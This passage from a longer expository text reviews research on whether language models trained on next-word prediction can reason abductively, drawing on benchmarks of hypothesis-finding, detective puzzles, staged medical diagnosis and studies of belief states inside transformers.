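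In Sun and Saparov's test, a program builds each world as a tree of made-up kinds, in which every rompus might be a dalpist. The height of the tree, from 1 to 4, sets the difficulty. The program adds members with ordinary names, such as Amy, and gives the kinds ordinary properties, such as being rainy. It then hides some facts at random and, for each one, adds about three observations that the hidden fact would explain. GPT-4o rewrites the statements in more natural English, and the model being tested has to work out the hidden facts.

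Sun and Saparov count inferring that all dalpists are rainy as induction, inferring that Jerry is a dalpist as abduction, and inferring that dalpists are a kind of rompus as a mixture of the two. Here is a small item, lightly reworded:

> Rompuses, sarpers and gergits are all dalpists.
> Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist.
> Observations: Amy, Pamela and Jerry are rainy.

The hidden fact is that dalpists are rainy, and all three observations follow from it. A model could also answer that rompuses are rainy, sarpers are rainy and Jerry is rainy. That answer explains the observations too, but it uses three hypotheses instead of one, and the hypothesis about Jerry repeats an observation.

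Sun and Saparov mark the answers in three ways. For weak accuracy, the observations only have to follow from the answer, so both answers above are correct. For strong accuracy, the answer has to match the hidden facts exactly, so the three-part answer is wrong. The third mark is a quality score based on Occam's razor, the principle that simpler theories are better if other things are equal:

$$q(H)=\frac{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}n(h)}{\frac{1}{|H^*|}\sum_{h\in H^*}n(h)}$$

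H is the model's set of hypotheses, H* is the set of hidden facts, and n(h) is how many times hypothesis h appears in the proofs of the observations. An answer scores 0 if it leaves any observation unexplained. In the example, the fact that dalpists are rainy appears in three proofs, so the denominator is 3. Each hypothesis in the three-part answer appears in one proof, so the numerator is 1 and the score is 1/3.

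### Correct but untidy answers

Some worlds have one hidden fact and others have several. Those with several grow quickly:

| Height of tree | Facts about the world | Observations | Hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 |

With a single hidden fact and a tree of height 1, all the models in the basic test scored above 80 per cent on both weak and strong accuracy. Scores fell unevenly as the trees grew taller. At height 4, Gemma 3 27B scored nearly 50 per cent on weak accuracy when it had to say what kind of thing someone was, but only about 10 per cent when it had to work out that one kind belonged to another.

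With several hidden facts, every model except GPT-4o scored above 80 per cent at height 1 but below 50 per cent at height 2, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. At height 4, the models still explained all the observations at least 20 per cent of the time, but they hardly ever found the simplest explanation.

A later version of the paper adds GPT-5.4. Both GPT-5.4 and the reasoning model o3 did consistently better than Llama 3 70B. Weak accuracy was often nearly perfect in the smaller worlds, but strong accuracy was clearly lower and fell faster as the worlds grew. So even the better models often explained everything they were supposed to, but not in the simplest way.

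The most common error at every height was adding unnecessary hypotheses. In one item, for example, dropants are a kind of gomper, and a model produced two hypotheses, that every gomper is rainy and that every dropant is rainy. The first was correct and already implied the second. Models also got relationships backwards, repeated observations as explanations, and mentioned things that were not in the problem.

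Some of this may come from a misunderstanding about what counts as a good answer. In the sample prompts, Sun and Saparov ask the model to explain all the observations but don't ask it to use as few hypotheses as possible. Eight worked examples from worlds of the same height improved strong accuracy at heights 3 and 4, while examples from the easiest worlds made no significant difference. The same-height examples could have taught the models to look for general hypotheses, or only shown them that Sun and Saparov wanted short answers.

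The simplest answer may also not be the best one. The hypothesis that all dalpists are rainy implies that rompuses, sarpers and Jerry are rainy, and it also covers gergits, which don't appear in the observations. It therefore can't be more probable than the three narrow hypotheses together. Sun and Saparov justify their score by assuming that a theory with fewer basic assumptions is more probable to begin with. That is a sensible rule, but the narrow answer is cautious rather than illogical.

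Sun and Saparov checked their quality score against human judgement by asking three people with graduate degrees to choose the best of three answers to each of 100 questions. The majority's choice had the highest quality score 79 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing and 51 per cent for a rule based on length. However, the instructions told the three people to prefer concise answers. Sun and Saparov conclude that models fall short of human-level parsimony, but they didn't have people solve the problems from scratch, and most people would surely struggle with a world of 47 facts and 20 observations.

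They also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3 4B, on problems of this kind. Strong accuracy rose by 11 points at height 1 but by only 1.5 at height 4. They trained it for a single pass through the problems, so the results don't show how much the model could have improved with more next-word training.

### Explaining and deducing with the same sentences

Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, reduced abduction further, to three short sentences. The prompt states that everything that was in a bag is white, and that these balls are white. The model has to choose the best explanation: the balls were in the bag, they were not in the bag, or neither is a good explanation. The right answer is that they were in the bag, because the rule would then make them white. To turn this into a deduction problem, the researchers swap the observation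 and the explanation, so the prompt states that the balls were in the bag and the model has to conclude that they are white.

Abe and colleagues filled eight such patterns with 27 sets of words to make 216 abduction problems and 216 deduction problems. The right answer is "neither" for half the problems of each type. The table shows accuracy with no examples in the prompt and with eight. Guessing would score 33 per cent.

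| Model | Abduction, no examples | Abduction, eight examples | Deduction, no examples | Deduction, eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.0% | 29.6% | 33.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | 41.7% | 28.7% | 72.2% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37.5% | 28.7% | 43.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.0% | 75.5% | 53.2% | 84.7% |

Every model did better at deduction than abduction, and GPT-4 scored 67 points higher on deduction when given eight examples. Without examples, it solved 90 of the 108 problems that had a good explanation but none of the 108 where the answer was "neither".

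Those problems are strange. In one pattern, the premises are that all white things were in the bag and that these balls are white, so the balls must have been in the bag. Abe and colleagues nevertheless count "neither" as the correct answer, because the bag may have held things of other colours, so being in it wouldn't explain why the balls are white. GPT-4 answered that the balls were in the bag in every problem of this form. When Abe and colleagues marked all of GPT-4's abduction answers as if the task had been deduction, its score rose from 41.7 to 51.9 per cent.

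GPT-4 therefore often chose what followed from the sentences instead of what would explain them. Many people would probably confuse the two as well, but the study includes no human scores. Llama 3 70B's score rose from 37.0 to 75.5 per cent after eight examples, which suggests that it could make the distinction once it had seen what the researchers meant.

The study also tested for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its content is believable. Some of the rules agree with common sense, such as one that everybody who had a fun time is smiling, and others contradict it, such as one that everything made in a sweet restaurant is spicy, but the logic is the same. Without examples, GPT-4 solved 47.0 per cent of the abduction problems with believable rules and 34.8 per cent of those with unbelievable ones. There were 66 problems of each type, so the difference is only eight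 problems. However, all four models did worse with unbelievable rules, with and without examples, although the difference for Llama 3 70B with eight examples was only one problem.

Belief bias is to be expected in a model that favors likely text, since sentences about spicy cakes are rarer than sentences about smiling people, but people show it too. The study also used old models, including a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and the researchers limited answers to ten tokens, which left no room for written reasoning.

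### Finding one explanation and comparing several

Newer models are much better at this kind of formal problem when one explanation is enough. Salimi and colleagues' survey includes a test called AbductionRules, in which a model reads some facts and rules about animals and has to supply one missing fact that would make a given statement provable. GPT-4o got 95.2 per cent right and GPT-5.4 got 99.6. In a similar test, ProofWriter, the model has to list every such fact. GPT-5.4 gave the complete list, with nothing extra, only 21.5 per cent of the time. Its partial-credit score was 61.6 out of 100, so it often found some of the right facts but missed others or included wrong ones. The two tests differ in other ways too, but the gap is consistent with Sun and Saparov's finding that models can explain the observations without working out which hypotheses they need.

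Models' written reasoning also suggests that they have trouble comparing hypotheses. For AbductionBench, Salimi and colleagues used a language model to rate the written reasoning of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.6 Luna on scales from 0 to 1. The average rating for how fully the model compared hypotheses was 0.62 when the final answer was right and 0.52 when it was wrong. Reasoning that led to wrong answers also covered less of the evidence (0.61 against 0.72) but included a wider variety of hypotheses, so models that answered wrongly did not usually lack hypotheses. The differences are modest, and they may partly arise because harder questions make it difficult for any model both to compare the options and to answer correctly.

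Missing knowledge cannot explain the untidy answers about dalpists, because the prompt contained every fact. A preference for likely text is also an unlikely cause, since "gompers are rainy" and "dropants are rainy" are equally unfamiliar phrases. The models may instead have compared hypotheses poorly, or the prompts may not have made clear how much comparing to do. The clearest sign of a preference for likely text is the belief bias in the syllogisms, where only the believability changes and the logic stays the same, but that evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024. UNcommonsense can't separate these causes, because any of them could produce a bad explanation of Kai's returned Kindle.

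Of these weaknesses, the preference for likely text is the easiest to trace to next-word prediction, because training rewards it. The difficulty with comparing explanations has a less direct link. People usually write down the explanation they settled on and leave out the ones they rejected, so the training text may contain few examples of comparison.

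## Detective stories and diagnoses: many clues, and clues that arrive in turn

People seldom write down the explanations they rejected, but detective novelists do, by introducing several suspects and ruling out all but one. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, used such a novel as an example to argue that a model can learn to reason by predicting the next word.

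Sutskever made the argument in March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Thompson (2023) published the conversation as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. In his example, a model has read a complicated detective novel up to the last page, where the detective gathers everyone, promises to "reveal the identity of whoever committed the crime", and is about to say the name. To predict that next word, the model has to work out who did it. Sutskever concluded that the better a model predicts such words, the better it understands the text.

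The detective novel example avoids a common objection to learning from human text, that a model which perfectly predicts what crowd workers write will repeat their mistakes. The novelist knows who did it, so the name on the last page is right even if most readers would have guessed wrong. If the clues are sufficient, a perfect predictor of detective novels would be a better detective than most of their readers.

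But the argument covers only what a model must be able to do if it predicts the name well. It doesn't show that training will produce such a model. Sutskever told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that a model can predict text well only if it understands what in the world produced it. That leaves open how well a real model predicts, and how it does so.

Training rewards a model only slightly for solving the crime. A model that can't tell which of four suspects is guilty gives the right name a probability of 0.25, which is a loss of 1.39. A model that has solved the case might give it 0.95, a loss of 0.05. In a novel of 80,000 words, that difference lowers the average loss by less than 0.00002 per word. The model would gain as much by making 134 ordinary words 1 per cent more probable each, which requires no inference about the crime. This calculation somewhat understates Sutskever's case, because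 a model that follows the plot will also predict many earlier words better, and it can learn from thousands of mysteries. Still, easier improvements are available almost everywhere in the text, and training may end before the model has learned the hard ones.

A model can also predict the culprit's name without solving the case. Fictional detectives often explain the whole case before they name anyone, so the model can predict the name from the explanation alone. If the novel is famous, the model's training data may include a plot summary.

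Sutskever himself was cautious about how well models can reason. He told Huang that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go, and that asking a model to think out loud helps a great deal. When Patel suggested that models were bad at multi-step reasoning, Sutskever replied that they were bad at it when they couldn't think out loud. A model can't think out loud in his detective story example, because the culprit's name comes straight after "is".

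He later doubted how much further this kind of training would go. In December 2024 he told a conference that "Pre-training as we know it will end" (New Savanna, 2024). Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* quotes him as calling language models' ability to generalise "inadequate". Neither remark contradicts the detective argument, which is about what good prediction requires, not how to achieve it.

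### Five-minute mysteries

In *True Detective*, Del and Fishel (2022) built a test close to Sutskever's example. It consists of 191 mysteries from the website 5 Minute Mystery, averaging about 1,200 words each. Near the end of each story, a character usually announces that they know who is guilty, and the reader has to choose from a list. The list has four options in 160 of the puzzles, five in 30 and three in one.

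The site asks its writers for stories that sixth to eighth graders can read, but people find the puzzles hard. About 2,000 people tried each one, and their first attempts were right 47 per cent of the time on average, compared with 24 per cent for guessing. A model can therefore fail half the puzzles and still do as well as the average visitor to the site. True Detective doesn't test the effortless inference that makes people think of a burglar when they hear about Jenny's house.

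Despite the low average, most of the stories probably contain enough clues, at least for readers who have learned how such stories work. The ten best solvers got 80 to 90 per cent right, which can't be luck. If everyone on the site were equally good and tried every puzzle, the luckiest of 20,000 people would get only about 61 per cent. Del and Fishel accept that some of the puzzles may be unfair.

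Del and Fishel tested GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5, an improved GPT-3. The models answered immediately, wrote out their reasoning first, or first read the story author's solution, which explains the clues in about 265 words.

| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | With the author's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, trained on instructions | 28% | 26% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, also trained on human preferences | 26% | 29% | 63% |
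| GPT-4 | 27% | 38% | 83% |

The direct answers are the closest match to Sutskever's example, since the model has to name the culprit immediately after reading the story. The match is imperfect because GPT-4 had been through post-training and was answering a question, not continuing a novel. GPT-4 solved only about five more puzzles than guessing would have, which could easily be chance. Sutskever had told Huang that GPT-4 predicts the next word more accurately than the model behind ChatGPT, but that brought no visible benefit here.

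Writing out its reasoning helped GPT-4 solve about 21 more puzzles, though it still scored nine points below the average person. When given the author's solution, it did about as well as the best human solvers, who had no such help. So GPT-4 could usually follow a good explanation but seldom found one itself. If a novel's detective explains the case before naming the culprit, a model like this could predict the name well without learning to solve the case.

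Models have since overtaken the average person. In AbductionBench, Salimi and colleagues gave 50 of the puzzles to their eight models, and the best one scored 73.3 per cent. With only 50 puzzles, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60 to 84 per cent, so it is unclear whether it matches the best human solvers. Jev, which makes choices but writes no text, scored 36.0 per cent, although it had scored 86.7 per cent on ART. Choosing between two sentences is evidently much easier than weighing several suspects against three pages of clues.

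Some of the improvement could come from memory. *Watson & Holmes (2026)* notes that the puzzles come from a public website, so models may have seen them in training. It also describes WHODUNIT, a test even closer to Sutskever's example because it uses published detective fiction by writers such as Agatha Christie and Arthur Conan Doyle. The stories have a median length of about 220 pages, and the model has to give the culprit's exact name. GPT-4o named the culprit correctly in 84 per cent of them.

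That is more than twice GPT-4's score on the five-minute puzzles, even though the stories are far longer and there is no list of suspects. GPT-4o is a newer model, but the most likely reason for the higher score is that its training data included the stories or writing about them. When researchers changed the characters' names, the score fell by only 1 to 3 per cent. This doesn't rule out memory, because a reader who knows an Agatha Christie plot will usually recognise it even with different names.

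### Evidence in instalments

The mysteries in True Detective give the reader all the clues at once. Detectives and doctors usually get them a few at a time, and an explanation that looked good at first can turn out to be a bad one. For two competing explanations, h₁ and h₂, and pieces of evidence e₁ to eₙ, Bayes' rule shows how far to change one's mind:

$$\frac{P(h_1\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}{P(h_2\mid e_1,\dots,e_n)}=\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(e_i\mid h_1,e_1,\dots,e_{i-1})}{P(e_i\mid h_2,e_1,\dots,e_{i-1})}$$

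Suppose Jenny at first thinks a burglar is three times as likely as the neighbour's dog to have made the mess. Then she notices that nothing is missing, which is five times as likely if it was the dog. Then she finds paw prints on the sofa, which are 20 times as likely if it was the dog. The odds on the burglar are now 3 × 1/5 × 1/20 = 0.03, so the dog is the better explanation by about 33 to 1. She should reach the same odds if she finds the paw prints first. As with the simpler formula for Jenny's mess, a next-word predictor could in principle compute every factor.

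Salimi and colleagues tested whether models revise their answers as they receive more evidence, using cases from AthenaBench in which the culprit is a hacking group. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, such as the group's profile and motives, the techniques it used and past incidents. The model received them over four to six turns and named one group after each turn. It had access to all the earlier evidence and its own earlier answers, but couldn't request more evidence or choose the order. Eight models worked through 50 cases each, for a total of 400 episodes.

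In 78.5 per cent of the episodes, the model named the same group at every turn, even though its first answer was usually wrong. The reported scores imply that the first answer was right in 74 episodes and wrong in 326. Only seven of the wrong first answers had been corrected by the last turn, and two of the right ones had been replaced by wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, saw its score rise from 40 to 44 per cent over all the turns.

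Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence. That is plausible, but some models may have lacked the knowledge to identify the right group. Qwen 3.5 2B changed its answer in 48 per cent of its episodes and never identified the right group, so inflexibility was not its main problem. The order of the evidence could matter too. If a group's profile comes first and is the best clue, a sensible analyst might have little reason to switch after seeing the rest. A score for human analysts would help settle this.

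Next-word prediction may also contribute directly. The model's earlier answers remain in its context, and in ordinary text a person who has named the same suspect three times will usually name that suspect again. To test this, researchers could give a model all the evidence at once, without its earlier answers. If it did much better, its earlier answers would be part of the problem.

For these episodes, Salimi and colleagues asked the models to answer without a chain of thought. They also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, except in Gemini 3.8 Flash, where they could only set it to minimal. GPT-4 had done little better than guessing on True Detective under similar conditions. The result therefore shows how models revise their first impressions with little or no reasoning, and they might do better with more.

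Room to think doesn't guarantee useful revision, though. Salimi and colleagues also studied the reasoning that models wrote out on tasks that supplied all the evidence at once. Reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more doubt and backtracking around the middle than reasoning that led to right ones, and more unresolved contradictions from the first steps. Models often changed course without finding the right answer. This doesn't show that changing course is harmful, because harder questions probably cause both hesitation and mistakes.

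### A system that orders its own tests

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced a study, published in *Science*, in which a language model did very well with evidence that arrived in stages.

Most medical evaluations of language models present the whole case at once, often as a multiple-choice question. Nori, Daswani and colleagues argue in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that this format misses how physicians revise their ideas and choose the next question or test based on what they have just learned.

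The study used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. A physician or an AI system starts with a short summary of the case, asks questions and orders tests, and decides when to stop and give a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full file and reveals only what they ask for, making up realistic results for tests that the original doctors never ran.

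Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates it after each result. The second chooses up to three tests per round, preferring those that would distinguish between these diseases. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth monitors costs, and the fifth checks that the reasoning is consistent.

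In one case, a patient had been falling for months, had weak legs, bruised easily, and was losing teeth. GPT-5 working alone focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests, and gave a vague explanation involving several factors. MAI-DxO linked the patient's bleeding gums and tooth loss to a stomach bypass and a diet lacking fruit, proposed scurvy, and confirmed it with a vitamin C test.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average estimated cost per case |
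|---|---|---|
| Physicians without references | 22% | not reported by DoNews |
| Physicians with references | 36% | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| GPT-5 with MAI-DxO | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a limited budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |

On 325 cases from emergency departments, MAI-DxO diagnosed about 80 per cent correctly and physicians about 47 per cent. The comparison puts the physicians at a disadvantage because they were mostly generalists working alone, and a hospital would normally call in specialists for cases as difficult as those in the journal.

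### Why the results differ

The five roles are the most visible difference between Microsoft's system and the models in AbductionBench, but they account for little of the accuracy. GPT-5 alone was right 78.9 per cent of the time, and the roles added 4.3 points, or about 13 cases. They do seem to help with anchoring. DoNews reports that the researchers reviewed some of the cases and found that GPT-5 and o3 had sometimes stuck to their first idea when working alone. The same model plays all five doctors, so any gain comes from making better use of the medical knowledge it already has.

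The two studies also measured different things. AbductionBench recorded whether a model changed its answer, whereas Microsoft's 83 per cent counts only correct final diagnoses, which a system could reach without ever having favoured a wrong one. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes another medical study, in which Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues gave language models medical cases in stages. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*, all 21 models gave the right final diagnosis more than 90 per cent of the time but did poorly at listing the diseases that might explain the symptoms.

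Microsoft's system could also choose when to give its one diagnosis, while the models in the hacking cases had to name a group after the first few clues, and that answer stayed in their input at every later turn. The system could order a test that would decide between two diseases, as the vitamin C test did for scurvy. The models in the hacking cases could not request evidence, and the later clues they received may never have been decisive.

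However, models can still do badly when they choose their own evidence. AbductionBench includes three tests in which a model questions a simulated patient or examiner before giving a diagnosis, which is much closer to Microsoft's task. The best scores were only 40, 44 and 58 per cent. The models also asked worse questions as they went on. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of relevant questions and tests fell from 52 to 25 per cent, partly because the longest episodes tend to be the hardest. GPT-5 may have had a similar problem when used on its own, since adding the five roles cut the estimated cost of its diagnoses by about a third.

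Built-in reasoning could explain much of the remaining gap. Salimi and colleagues turned it off or set it to minimal for these medical tests too, and GPT-5.6 Luna, a later release than GPT-5, scored only 40, 22 and 52 per cent. OpenAI designed GPT-5 to reason at length before answering, and Microsoft had no obvious reason to turn this off. Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in *Science*, in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases. But the cases, simulated patients and models all differ between these studies, so none of them isolates the effect of reasoning.

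Some of the journal's cases may also have been in GPT-5's training data. Memorisation is a less likely explanation for the 80 per cent on emergency cases, since hospital records seldom appear on the web. Researchers could measure how much the reasoning contributes by running one model on the same unpublished cases with reasoning on and off, and counting how often it changes a wrong first diagnosis.

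## Inferring hidden causes: an experiment in which next-word training succeeds

Most of the results so far don't isolate the effect of next-word prediction. The strongest models have been through post-training, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly which stories, mysteries or medical cases were in the training data. Researchers can avoid both problems by inventing a world, generating text from it and training a small model on that text with the next-word loss alone.

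### What a good predictor has to track

Suppose Jenny's neighbour has a dog that is sometimes at home and sometimes away. Each evening Jenny writes down one word, "bark" or "quiet". She writes "bark" with probability 0.8 when the dog is at home, and with probability 0.1 when it is away, because other dogs in the street bark too. From one evening to the next, the dog stays where it is with probability 0.9. (The numbers are invented.) A model reads the list, which never mentions where the dog is, and has to predict the next word.

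At the start, home and away are equally likely, so the probability of "bark" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. The first word is "bark". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the dog was at home is then 0.40/0.45, or about 0.89. The dog may leave before the next evening, which lowers the probability that it is at home to 0.89 × 0.9 + 0.11 × 0.1 ≈ 0.81. The probability of another "bark" is therefore 0.81 × 0.8 + 0.19 × 0.1 ≈ 0.67.

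The latest word alone is not enough for a good forecast. After "bark, quiet" the probability of "bark" is 0.44, but after "quiet, quiet" it is only 0.21. The best predictor has to carry something forward from the earlier words, and all it needs is the probability that the dog is at home. Researchers call this probability, or the list of probabilities if there are more than two states, a belief. The general rule for updating it is

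$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

Here η is the old belief, η′ is the new one and x is the symbol just seen. The table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives, for each pair of states, the probability of producing x and moving from the first state to the second. Dividing by the denominator, which is the total probability of x, makes the probabilities in the new belief add up to 1. In the example, "bark" turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.365, 0.085)/0.45, or about (0.81, 0.19).

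The dog is a hidden cause of the barking, so this update is part of abduction. The same kind of calculation made a burglar a less likely explanation once there were paw prints. Sutskever's argument about detective novels did not show whether training a real network would produce such inferences.

### Beliefs inside a small transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, using a process called Mess3 that has three hidden states and produces the letters A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then produces the letter that belongs to its current state with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. After a long run of As, a single B is probably noise, but several Bs suggest that the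 state has changed.

The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next letter. It had four layers, represented each position in the text by 64 numbers, and could read ten letters at a time. The training data contained only the letters, not the states.

A belief about Mess3 consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state. Every sequence of letters leads to one point, and together the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The theory predicts this pattern without reference to the network.

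The researchers used linear regression to look for the pattern in the network. They searched for one set of weights that would turn the 64 numbers in the final layer into the three correct probabilities, whatever letters the model had read. The result closely reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02 in a probability.

With 64 numbers to combine, a regression might find a pattern that isn't really there, but weights fitted on 20 per cent of the data worked about as well on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched their sequences, the fractal collapsed to a point in the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, as the model's predictions improved.

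In Mess3, beliefs about the hidden state and forecasts of the next letter contain the same information, so a network that stored only the forecasts could produce the same picture. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process that produces symbols in groups of three: two random bits, then a 1 if the bits differ and a 0 if they match. A reader who knows that a new group is about to start gives 0 and 1 equal chances. A reader who has just seen the first bit does too, but is one step closer to a symbol that can be predicted with certainty.

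The network represented such cases differently. The distances between its internal representations matched the distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, but those between next-symbol forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. So training on the next symbol had also produced information about later symbols, which makes sense because each of them eventually becomes the next one. This information was spread over several layers, and no single layer contained all of it.

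This is strong evidence that next-word training can teach a model to infer hidden causes, but the conditions were very favourable. A three-letter alphabet allows only 59,049 ten-letter strings, and the model trained on tens of millions of sequences, so it had seen the common strings many thousands of times.

### From toy worlds towards text

Shai and colleagues had shown that the beliefs were present, but not that the network used them. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beliefs in Feedback*, using sequences produced by two hidden agents that respond to each other. A linear readout recovered the network's belief about each agent with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced its belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original forecast and the one implied by the new belief. The network was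 therefore using the belief to predict, although the method did not work for every process they tried.

The update rule takes symbols one at a time, while a transformer processes a whole passage in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) argues that the parts of the network that combine information from earlier positions carry out a partial version of Bayesian updating suited to parallel processing.

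Everyday events often have several causes at once. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five hidden processes side by side and merged their outputs into a single stream with 432 possible symbols. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking the processes separately takes only ten. The trained network used about ten, although the data did not explicitly indicate that there were five processes. When the processes were not fully separable, networks still treated them as separate early in training, which made their predictions worse, and corrected this only later.

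In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues moved from toy networks to six open language models, including Qwen3.5-9B. They gave the models 20,000-letter sequences generated by 40 hidden-state processes, 30 of which they designed for the study. Without further training, the models encoded the correct beliefs in their internal activity, with peak R² from 0.83 to 0.99. Changing the encoded belief changed the prediction.

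These models had to work out an unfamiliar process as well as its current state, which is closer to explaining something new. But their predictions took 5,000 to 10,000 letters to settle, whereas people need only two sentences to suspect a burglar. Even after settling, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as good as those of a simple rule that looks at the last three to five letters. The researchers had also selected processes that the models could predict well.

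Nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text, so Jerpelea (2026) added a known one in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*. While a language model wrote documents, Jerpelea nudged its internal activity at every token in one of eight directions. The directions formed a ring, and the nudge switched at random to one of the two neighbouring directions about every 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters to predict the next word in about 100 million tokens of this text. A readout of the new model's internal activity identified the current direction 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing and 76.2 per cent for an observer with full knowledge of the writing process.

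The fit to the correct beliefs was much looser than in the toy worlds, with an R² of 0.49. A comparison model, trained on text in which the nudge could switch to any of the other seven directions, reached 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the success therefore came from recognising traces of the current direction, and only a little from learning which direction tends to follow which.

### Causes that don't help prediction

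Training a model to predict doesn't push it to infer a cause if something simpler predicts equally well. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the positions of planets in ten million simulated sequences. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. But when they fine-tuned it to give the gravitational force on each planet, its answers followed no sensible law and implied a different formula for each sample of solar systems. Orbits are ellipses, so a model can predict them by continuing the ellipse, without representing gravity at all.

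Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that the outcome depends on how the network receives its data. They gave it positions as continuous numbers instead of tokens and added noise during training to make it more stable. With a long context, it fitted ellipses. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit the whole curve, and its internal activity came to represent the forces. So prediction can lead to the underlying law if the network can't rely on fitting the curve. Restricting the context wouldn't work for a language model reading detective novels, because the decisive clue may be 200 pages back.

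Vafa and colleagues found something similar in models trained on moves from the board game Othello. When fine-tuned to reconstruct the board, the models often got it wrong but recovered "enough of" it to determine which moves were legal. For Jenny's story, this means that training rewards a model for distinguishing a burglar from a dog only if the later text depends on which it was. The distinction helps if Jenny calls the police about a burglar and the neighbour about a dog, but not if she tidies up in both cases.

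A model may not form a belief even when it would be useful. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can look back at all the earlier words, so nothing forces it to summarise them as it goes along. They add another training objective, in which the model's current internal state and the next word must be enough to predict its next internal state. They prove that a model that meets both objectives perfectly must have a belief that contains all the information in the earlier words that helps predict later ones. Next-word training alone does not guarantee this, and it fails to teach one simple path-finding puzzle at all.

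### Entailment in the probabilities of sentences

A hidden state leaves traces in the symbols it produces. Meaning might leave similar traces in text, because what people say next depends on what they have already said. After "I have two cats", few people would add "I have a cat", since the listener would already know that.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, turned this observation into a theorem. Let x and y be sentences and let $ mark the end of a text. Then x entails y exactly when

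$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

The left side compares how often a speaker says y after x with how often the speaker stops after x. The right side makes the same comparison with y in place of x. If x entails y, saying y after x is as pointless as saying y twice.

In an invented example, people who have said "I have two cats" stop with probability 0.1 and add "I have a cat" with probability 0.0001, so the ratio of adding to stopping is 0.001. People who have said "I have a cat" stop with probability 0.2 and repeat themselves with probability 0.0002. The ratio is again 0.001, so "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat". People would be much more likely to add "I have a dog" after "I have two cats" than after "I have a dog", so those ratios would differ.

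The theorem assumes speakers who try to be informative and brief and who gain nothing by repeating what the listener already knows. It also assumes a model with perfect probabilities. Estimating these by counting would take about 10¹⁰ sentences (roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3) if each sentence had four words, and about 10¹⁷ if each had ten. A real model might generalise from less, but the formula depends on the probability of an immediate repetition. Such repetitions are so rare in text that estimating their probability badly adds little to the training loss.

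In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the formula on language models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 70B. On general collections of sentence pairs, the scores distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance, but in the opposite direction from the theorem's prediction, because entailed sentences were more likely to follow, not less.

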